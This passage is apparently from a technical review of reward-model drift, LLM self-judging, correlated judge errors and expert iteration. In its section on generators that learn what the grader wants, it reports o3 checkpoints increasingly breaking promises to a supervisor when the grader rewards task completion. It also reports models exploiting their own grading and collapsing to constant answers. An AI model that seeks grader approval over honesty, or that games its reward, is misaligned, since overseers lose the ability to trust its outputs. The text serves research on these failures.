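Let L₁(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the first generator, and Lₜ(θ) its loss on pairs from the generator in round t. With unlimited data, standard training finds the parameters θ₁ that minimize L₁. But the generator in round t needs scores from the parameters θₜ that minimize Lₜ. By definition,

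Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

The two sides are equal if the generator hasn't changed, or if some setting of the parameters matches human preferences everywhere, because that setting minimizes both losses. Otherwise θ₁ is usually a worse choice for the later generator, and more data only brings the reward model closer to θ₁. Training the generator against this reward model may therefore never produce the best generator, even with unlimited computation.

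Suppose the quality of an answer with x hundred words is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words, and the reward model can only score answers in proportion to their length. The first generator writes up to 200 words, so the longer of two answers is always better. The reward model learns to favor length and ranks every pair correctly. Optimizing the generator against this reward model makes its answers longer. Once they all have between 200 and 400 words, the shorter of two answers is always better, and the same reward model ranks every pair wrongly. Training the reward model on more comparisons from the first generator would not fix this, because the longer answer is better in all of them.

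Real reward models are far more flexible than this. But they are trained on few or no comparisons from the regions that a later generator reaches, so they have to extrapolate when scoring outputs there.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current generator. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current generator would be likely to write. For a pair of answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

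w = (pₜ(A) / p₁(A)) · (pₜ(B) / p₁(B))

A pair counts nine times if the current generator is three times as likely as the first to produce each answer, and one ninth if it is a third as likely to produce each. The average weighted loss on the old pairs then equals the average unweighted loss on pairs from the current generator. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss leads to θₜ.

Recomputing the weights after every small update would take too much computation, so they work in stages. They train the first reward model as usual and optimize the generator against it for 100,000 samples. They then compute the weights, train a new reward model on the weighted comparisons, and continue optimizing the generator against the new model. At each switch, they also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest generator instead of the first one.

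They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot conversations, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table gives the share of answers that the gold model scored above a reference answer.

| Task and generator | Standard reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
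| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, the figure for Pythia 1B summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra training increased the running time by about a fifth and made the chat answers slightly less varied.

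But most of the improvement may come from changing the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6% and two stages of the full method reached 68.6%. Changing only the reference point, while keeping the original reward model, reached 67.5%. Reweighting therefore accounted for about one percentage point of the nine-point gain, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

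This is probably because Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten the weights almost completely. Small changes in each token's probability multiply over a whole text. If the current generator makes every token 10% more probable than the first generator did, a pair of 50-token answers has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Without flattening, a few such pairs would determine the whole fit, so the result would depend on which pairs happened to be sampled. The error bound in the mathematical guarantee grows in proportion to the largest weight.

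To limit this variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 14,000 into 1.01 and one millionth into 0.99. They also used a blended ratio that capped the weights further. The resulting reward model is more stable but close to an unweighted one. In a small two-dimensional example that needed no flattening, reweighting restored the reward model's accuracy and gave a nearly optimal result after three stages.

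The correction is therefore most reliable when the generators are still similar, which is when it is least needed. It also can't account for an exploit that appears in none of the answers in the original comparisons, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

### Features that reward models overvalue

Reward models have measurable biases even before a generator trains against them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For 100 pairs per feature, three people chose the better version, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the reward models' scores.

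Across reward models and prompted judges, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. But a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a mistake. The models favored list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked it too, and the reward models' choices conflicted with theirs in only about 15% of cases.

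The training data explains some of this. In a sample of the comparisons behind the four reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A small imbalance can lead a reward model to treat a feature as a sign of quality. Adding rewritten examples that penalized the five features reduced the average conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

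Efforts to remove a bias can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader on the standard benchmark RewardBench 2. It compared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a correct one of about 480 words and a wrong one of about 180 words. An older reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and favored some short wrong answers over long correct ones.

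All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, the confident version usually scored higher than the hesitant one. The models also favored answers that agreed with the user. On questions that a model otherwise ranked correctly, a wrong suggestion from the user made the wrong answer score higher in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

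Repeated selection can turn a modest penalty into a large change in the data. In the curation loop of Ferbach and colleagues, if each pick is made from many candidates, a half-point penalty for expressing doubt would reduce the share of hesitant answers among equally good ones from 30% to 0.3% in ten rounds. The generator would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a generator to see whether such shifts occur, but related work supports the mechanism. In a toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative, even though it was never part of the reward. It couldn't spread if no output had it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions for a real language model, based on how common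 a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favors it. Scores should rise faster when answers differ more in score, as in the loop of Ferbach and colleagues, and predictions based on this correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

Fein and colleagues reduced simple biases with little computation. To find the direction that represents length inside the reward model, they averaged its internal activations on long answers and subtracted the average on short ones. They then removed that component from the activations before computing the score. In the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections reduced the biases related to doubt and answer position, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point.

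The correction did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing that bias also made the reward models less likely to favor correct answers that the user had suggested. Reducing the length bias had little effect on which mathematics answers the reward models selected. When they chose among 64 candidates, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### When a KL penalty helps

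Developers usually try to limit these problems by penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

(average score) − β · (KL divergence from the starting generator)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. It helps if the reward model is more accurate near the starting point, since a stronger penalty keeps the generator there. But it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher than without a penalty, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

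*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a divergence penalty can guarantee better results. It treats the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and both have light tails, meaning extreme values are exponentially rare, average quality rises without limit as the penalty is weakened, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, a generator can achieve an enormous average score with almost no divergence and no improvement in quality.

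For example, suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², a heavy-tailed distribution. An error above one million then occurs once in a trillion answers from the starting generator. Raising that frequency to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 stay as they were, so quality hardly changes and the penalty is negligible. If scores had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

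Cutoffs fail in a similar way. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true quality of 3, the other half have a quality of 0, and the errors follow the same 1/t² rule, starting at 1. With a cutoff of 4, 94% of the accepted answers are good. The share falls to 67% at a cutoff of 10 and 52% at a cutoff of 100, barely better than the 50% without a filter. At very high cutoffs, nearly every accepted answer passes because of a huge error, and good answers are hardly more likely to have one than bad answers. Kwa and colleagues proved this result for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. When errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, raising the cutoff keeps improving the accepted answers.

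The reward models tested appear to be in the safe category. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed. In a search for token sequences with extreme scores, the best one scored only about two points above average and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.

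Light-tailed errors guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize only if the errors are also independent of quality. The measured biases make independence doubtful. For example, if people express doubt more often when they answer carefully, a penalty on doubt disproportionately lowers the scores of careful answers. Kwa and colleagues themselves expect independence to fail in practice. Capping the score would prevent errors from growing without bound, but it wouldn't correct the ranking of ordinary answers.

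### Generators that learn what the grader wants

In all these cases, the generator drifts towards high scores without any internal representation of the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their generators too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger generators.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reported signs of a more direct adaptation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. This dependence is hard to observe because a model that seeks high scores from its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

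Researchers separated the influence of the grader's wishes from that of OpenAI leadership's wishes by fine-tuning copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how a model behaves, so a difference between the copies shows whose wishes have more influence. The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party in tests on short Python tasks.

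They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between completing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Over 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's style preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

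Good outputs may therefore depend on what the generator believes the filter checks. A developer could measure a low false-accept rate while the generator believes the filter checks for honesty, then get different behavior once that belief changes. But Højmark and colleagues didn't measure a filter's error rates or study models that train only on accepted samples, as in expert iteration. Their documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model fitted to comparisons, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

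Højmark and colleagues suggest that training may favor this strategy because attention to the grader works in many different tasks, whereas most other shortcuts work in only a few. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues likewise predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking. Variety usually helps a generator avoid narrow habits, so if this prediction is right, developers may have to accept more drift toward reward-seeking to reduce drift toward narrow habits.

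## What happens when a model, or a close relative, judges its own output?

A reward model trained before the first round stays the same while the generator drifts. When the generator judges its own output, the judge changes in every round along with the text it grades. Developers hope that writing and judging will improve together, but a model that gets a fact wrong when it writes will probably also get it wrong when it grades.

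### When judging is easier than writing

Self-judging makes sense because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the number puzzle Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Making 98 from 4, 17 and 30 takes trial and error, but confirming that 4 × 17 + 30 = 98 takes one line.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define this advantage precisely. A model answers a question several times, and some rule selects one of the answers. There is a positive *generation–verification gap* if

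P(selected answer is right) > P(single answer is right)

When the gap is positive, the selected answers are better than the model's average answer, so training on them can help. But the gap depends on the generator. Once a generator always gives the answer the rule would select, the gap is zero and training on the selected answers can't improve it further.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, using each model's verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to exploit their own grading. The verdicts then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It succeeded with both grading prompts tested,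 while the version without that tuning succeeded with only one. Countdown is a favorable case, though, because grading a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Few people would expect a model to grade an essay or a legal argument as reliably.

### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as an early large-scale use of self-judgment, in which a model judges its own answers to revise and compare them. Zhang later replicated it on a small scale. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) places later "self-rewarding" and "meta-rewarding" methods in the same line of work. A self-rewarding model produces its own training rewards, and a meta-rewarding model also judges its own judgments.

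Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model first learns to grade answers from a small set of examples. In each round, it writes several answers to every prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable without a separate reward model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 10 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

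### How many rounds keep helping?

Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They reported both the plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the GPT-4 judge's preference for longer answers.

| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1.00 |
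| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1.85 |

The plain win rate rose in every round, so a developer who watched only that figure would have kept training. The corrected win rate rose only in the first round, and the next two rounds erased most of that gain. A weaker starting model showed the same pattern, rising from 10.7% to 12.6% and then returning to 10.7%.

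Part of the problem was that the models judged poorly. On a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences, the weaker model picked the right answer about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the stronger model about 60%, excluding pairs the judge scored as ties. Zhou and colleagues also compared the verdicts with an implicit score from the same model, based on how much DPO training had raised an answer's probability. In the weaker model, the verdicts and implicit scores disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, about as often as they would by chance.

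The remedy was to train the model to make the two signals agree, and to use only pairs on which they did. Together with a length penalty and several grading prompts, this raised the weaker model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and 24.9% over three rounds. A separate, fixed reward model also raised it in all three rounds, to 15.9%. So a reversal after one round isn't inevitable. But two signals from one model can agree on an error, and answers still doubled in length under the remedy. The stronger model's win rate barely rose in the third round, from 34.8% to 35.0%.

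Self-rewarding training can also stall because the chosen and rejected answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score both sets of answers. The gap between the two sets of scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so if the two are nearly identical, these changes cancel out and the model learns almost nothing.

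To keep the gap between chosen and rejected answers open, they took rejected answers from the original model when those scored lower, and chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead when those scored higher. Two rounds of this reached a win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. The change strengthens the training signal but doesn't correct the judge, which is still the current model. When the judge is wrong, the stronger signal also pushes the model harder in the wrong direction.

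In a version of the same experiments closer to expert iteration, the model trained on its own highest-rated answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then fell to 8.8% and finally 6.6%.

A model's judging skill does keep pace with its output in some settings. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a model comparing individual reasoning steps, instead of whole answers, improved at both judging and mathematics over the rounds. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text trained on comparisons it had made itself. Its average score on two outside benchmarks rose by 10% in the first of four rounds and by about 3% in each later one. The share of training pairs it kept also rose, from 19% to 43%. A filter's acceptance rate can rise as the filter gets worse, so this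 increase alone would be weak evidence of better judging, but the outside benchmarks support that interpretation.

Developers can avoid a moving standard by freezing the judge. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a fixed judge may give steadier training, even if it is weaker, because changes in the generator no longer change the feedback. But a frozen judge may also limit how much the generator can improve. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote integration problems, solved them and trained on verdicts from its original version. It reached 43% on questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, which was an 8% improvement and slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. It then stopped improving, probably because of the judge's limits.

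### Why a panel of judges can share a blind spot

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and accept the majority verdict. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose every judge passes 20% of bad outputs, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of three judges pass a bad output is

3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose that every judge misses the same 15% of bad outputs, perhaps because those outputs contain a false belief common on the web. The judges err independently on the remaining 85%, just often enough that each still misses 20% of all bad outputs.

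| Judges voting | Bad outputs passed, independent errors | Bad outputs passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 15.0% |

Adding judges removes scattered errors but not the ones the judges share. These shared errors multiply over repeated training, like the exploits in the earlier example. If the next generator copies the data that the 15 judges accepted, the panel's false-accept rate rises from 15% to nearly 100% in the second round.

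Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

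Suppose a judge filters a generator's output by answering each question itself and accepting the generator's answer if the two match. The generator is right on 60% of questions, the judge is right on 80%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they do so on 60% of those questions, the error rate among accepted answers rises to 14%.

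Kim and colleagues simulated judges that grade answers by comparing them with their own. These judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They also underrated stronger models, because they couldn't recognize a right answer to a question they got wrong. As a generator overtakes a fixed judge of this kind, the judge rejects more of the generator's correct answers, so the true-accept rate falls. A judge that reads the generator's reasoning might do better, but it might also be convinced by a fluent mistake.

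Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. But pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for those similarities. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

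In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also included weak models, which lowers its score, so the gap doesn't measure shared error alone.

Judges of open-ended answers show a similar pattern. For *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in seven languages, people compared 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons,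 all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A vote of the five judges scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with people, no better than the best single judge's 49.4, and larger panels scored lower.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Only one person labeled each pair, though another checked the label, and a mistaken label makes every judge that chose correctly look wrong at once. More than half of the unanimous errors also involved judges picking a winner where the annotator saw a tie. But the pattern matches the multiple-choice results, where the correct answers are known. Judges from different model families agreed about as much as judges from the same family, so using different families brought little independence, as in the multiple-choice data.

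Asking a judge to explain its verdicts doesn't reliably expose its errors. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people the judges' explanations without the answers. When a verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations let readers identify the answer the judge had preferred, and only 2% pointed to the answer that people had preferred. A developer who reads only the explanations would find most wrong verdicts well argued.

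### Measuring self-preference apart from quality

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, above their real quality. A high rating for its own answer doesn't prove self-preference, because the judge may have written the better answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by subtracting a reference verdict. Let δ be the real difference in quality between the judge's own answer and another model's, and b the bonus that the judge gives itself. In the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and an unbiased judge prefers it with probability σ(δ). The measure of self-preference is the average difference:

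average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The reference, or "gold", verdicts combined the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Comparing a model's verdicts with these can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the gold verdicts gave them 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested that Qwen favored itself, because Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen's a win rate of 50.0%.

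Larger models generally had less self-preference. It was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Models trained for long reasoning also favored their own output. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model of the same size and family.

Some of the difference between small and large judges may come from poor accuracy. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers 50% of the time. If the gold verdicts favored those answers 8% of the time, the judge would score 42 points of self-preference without any bias toward its own answers. The same bonus b also produces a smaller score when one answer is much better than the other. With b = 0.4, the score is 9.9 points when the answers are equally good and 1.5 points when the quality gap δ is 3.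 The gold judges are also language models. They agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test pairs, and they may share the preferences of the models they assess.

PRIMEAPE avoids some of these problems by using human labels and by comparing each judge with control judges on the same answers. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Judges didn't always favor related models, though. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavored those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety.

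In a self-training loop, all the candidates usually come from the judge's own model. If the judge raised every score equally, more candidates would pass a fixed cutoff, but their ranking wouldn't change. The ranking becomes biased if the increase depends on style, with the most familiar phrasing gaining the most. Chen and colleagues found evidence that style matters in this way. When another model rewrote both of the answers being compared in the same style, the self-preference of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Over repeated rounds, even a modest preference for familiar phrasing can displace other styles.

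### A reward for agreeing with yourself

When questions have a short final answer, a model can judge its own solutions without a grading prompt by treating its most common answer as correct. Shafayat and colleagues tested how long this self-agreement reward keeps helping. In each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Solutions that ended in the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more probable. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a second set of models in the same way, but rewarded solutions that ended in the true answer.

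The three training sets were 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 older problems from the AIME (an American high-school contest), and 17,398 mostly competition-style problems from the DAPO collection. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME and another contest, the AMC.

Training with the self-agreement reward roughly doubled the original model's average test accuracy at its peak, with each of the three training sets. With MATH and the older AIME problems, it essentially matched training on the true answers. With DAPO, test accuracy at first rose at a similar rate to training on the true answers, and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the level that training eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly.

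The reward could not serve as a warning, because it jumped just as the accuracy fell, when the model's answers became more consistent. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same moment, despite a small KL penalty. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few random words and a boxed 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8), the original model began to work through the cases, while the collapsed model wrote "espionage" and then 1.

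Shafayat and colleagues also saw the collapse on MATH when they trained for more than two passes over the data, and on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base.

### Why a constant answer gets the highest reward

The average reward on a question is the share of solutions that give the majority answer. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise gets an average reward of 0.7. A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward of 1 on every question, including those it has never seen. A perfect solver would get the same reward, but learning to write "1" is much easier than learning to solve every contest problem.

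Once the model reaches the constant answer, the reward no longer pushes it to change. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. If all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals that average, so the differences that drive learning are zero. The false-accept rate, as measured for other filters, is now 100%.

Early stopping prevents this by using a measure that the model can't improve just by making its answers agree. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on all the test sets, so Shafayat and colleagues could choose the stopping point using true answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170. They used these answers only to detect when the reward stopped tracking accuracy, not to train the model. Stopping early keeps the gains made up to that point, but it can't provide the further improvement that training on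 true answers brought.

Two other changes delayed or avoided the collapse within the available training time. In the first, the original model's majority answers served as fixed labels throughout. Accuracy was similar, and training was much more stable because a model that drifts towards answering 1 no longer changes the labels to match. In the second, the model trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by either the original model's accuracy or how often its answers agreed. Measuring agreement requires no true answers. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to the accuracy from training on the full set with true answers. But the reward soon settled near 0.9, leaving little to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

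### When agreement and confidence rewards work

He et al. tested five rewards that use only the model's own outputs or probabilities. One was majority agreement, and the other four were measures of confidence. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination of settings.

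The rewards failed in different ways. Majority agreement and one of the confidence measures declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text because repetition is easy to predict, which is also why a loop gets a good perplexity score.

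He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later errors by a process they call sharpening. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question match the majority. With a KL penalty of weight β, a full update on the agreement reward changes this share to

p′ = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three full updates. Real training moves in smaller steps, but if the majority answer never changes, its share provably approaches 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training on 25 single problems with one of the confidence rewards switched the model's most probable answer between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

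This theorem can't explain the whole collapse. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would level off at that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. For accuracy to fall, majority answers must change during training, as they do when a habit learned on some questions spreads to others.

Results with different numbers of training problems support this account. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model could become consistent by learning a separate answer to each, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed at 0.057. With 512, the divergence was about twice as large. The reward is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions than for long training on a large one. Shafayat and colleagues also found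 training stable on the 30 problems of a single contest.

Rising accuracy also doesn't prove that the majority answers were right. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the original majority answers were wrong, and training on those alone still improved accuracy on two other contests. They cite earlier work that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format, which would help even if the training answers were wrong. Some of the doubling in the experiment by Shafayat et al. could have the same cause.

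How long training stays stable depends strongly on the starting model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using a short run with the agreement reward to choose which model to train. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse by how often the reward matches the truth, so a developer without labels would need another way to detect it.

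Some systems use self-judgment only as a supplement to an outside check. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, a copy of the generator compares pairs of reasoning paths. The total reward is

(outcome reward) + α · (share of comparisons won)

If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is below 1, a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one. The judge's biases then affect only the ranking among answers with the same outcome.

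## Does checking answers protect expert iteration and self-play?

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace a judge's opinion with a test that compares the generator's final answer with a reference solution or runs its code against unit tests. This protects training well against persuasive nonsense, but not against flaws that the test doesn't examine. In self-play, the generator also writes the tasks, so those need checking too.

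### The expert-iteration algorithm

One round of expert iteration has four steps:

1. Sample k solutions to every problem in a fixed set.
2. Run the checker on each solution and discard the failures.
3. Cap the number of accepted solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. Fine-tune on what remains, and use the new model as the next generator.

If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 32 samples have a 28% chance of including a correct solution. Training on that solution should raise the success rate in the next round.

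A reward model or judge scores the whole text, so length, confidence or flattery can change the score. A checker that extracts only the final answer is unaffected by these features. If the right answer is 98, a solution that ends in 97 fails however well it is written, so the generator can't gain anything by improving its style. But the checker also doesn't measure the quality of the text before the answer.

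Many recent systems keep the failures and use the verdict as a reward r in reinforcement learning, a method called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As with the self-agreement reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

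### When the gains stopped in STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of expert iteration for language models in *STaR*. They had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write one solution to each problem, then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions with right answers. For problems the model failed, one variant gave it the answer as a hint and asked for the reasoning, then left the hint out of the training data.

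| Test | Trained to answer without reasoning | STaR | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| – share of training problems used | 100% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| – share of training problems used | 100% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

Improvement ended when the model stopped solving new training problems. In school mathematics, three quarters of the problems still contributed nothing after 36 rounds. On sums of up to five digits, the model without hints usually did badly on one length until it had mastered the next shorter one. With hints, it learned several lengths at once and reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. The method also needs a model that is already competent. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start improving even on sums.

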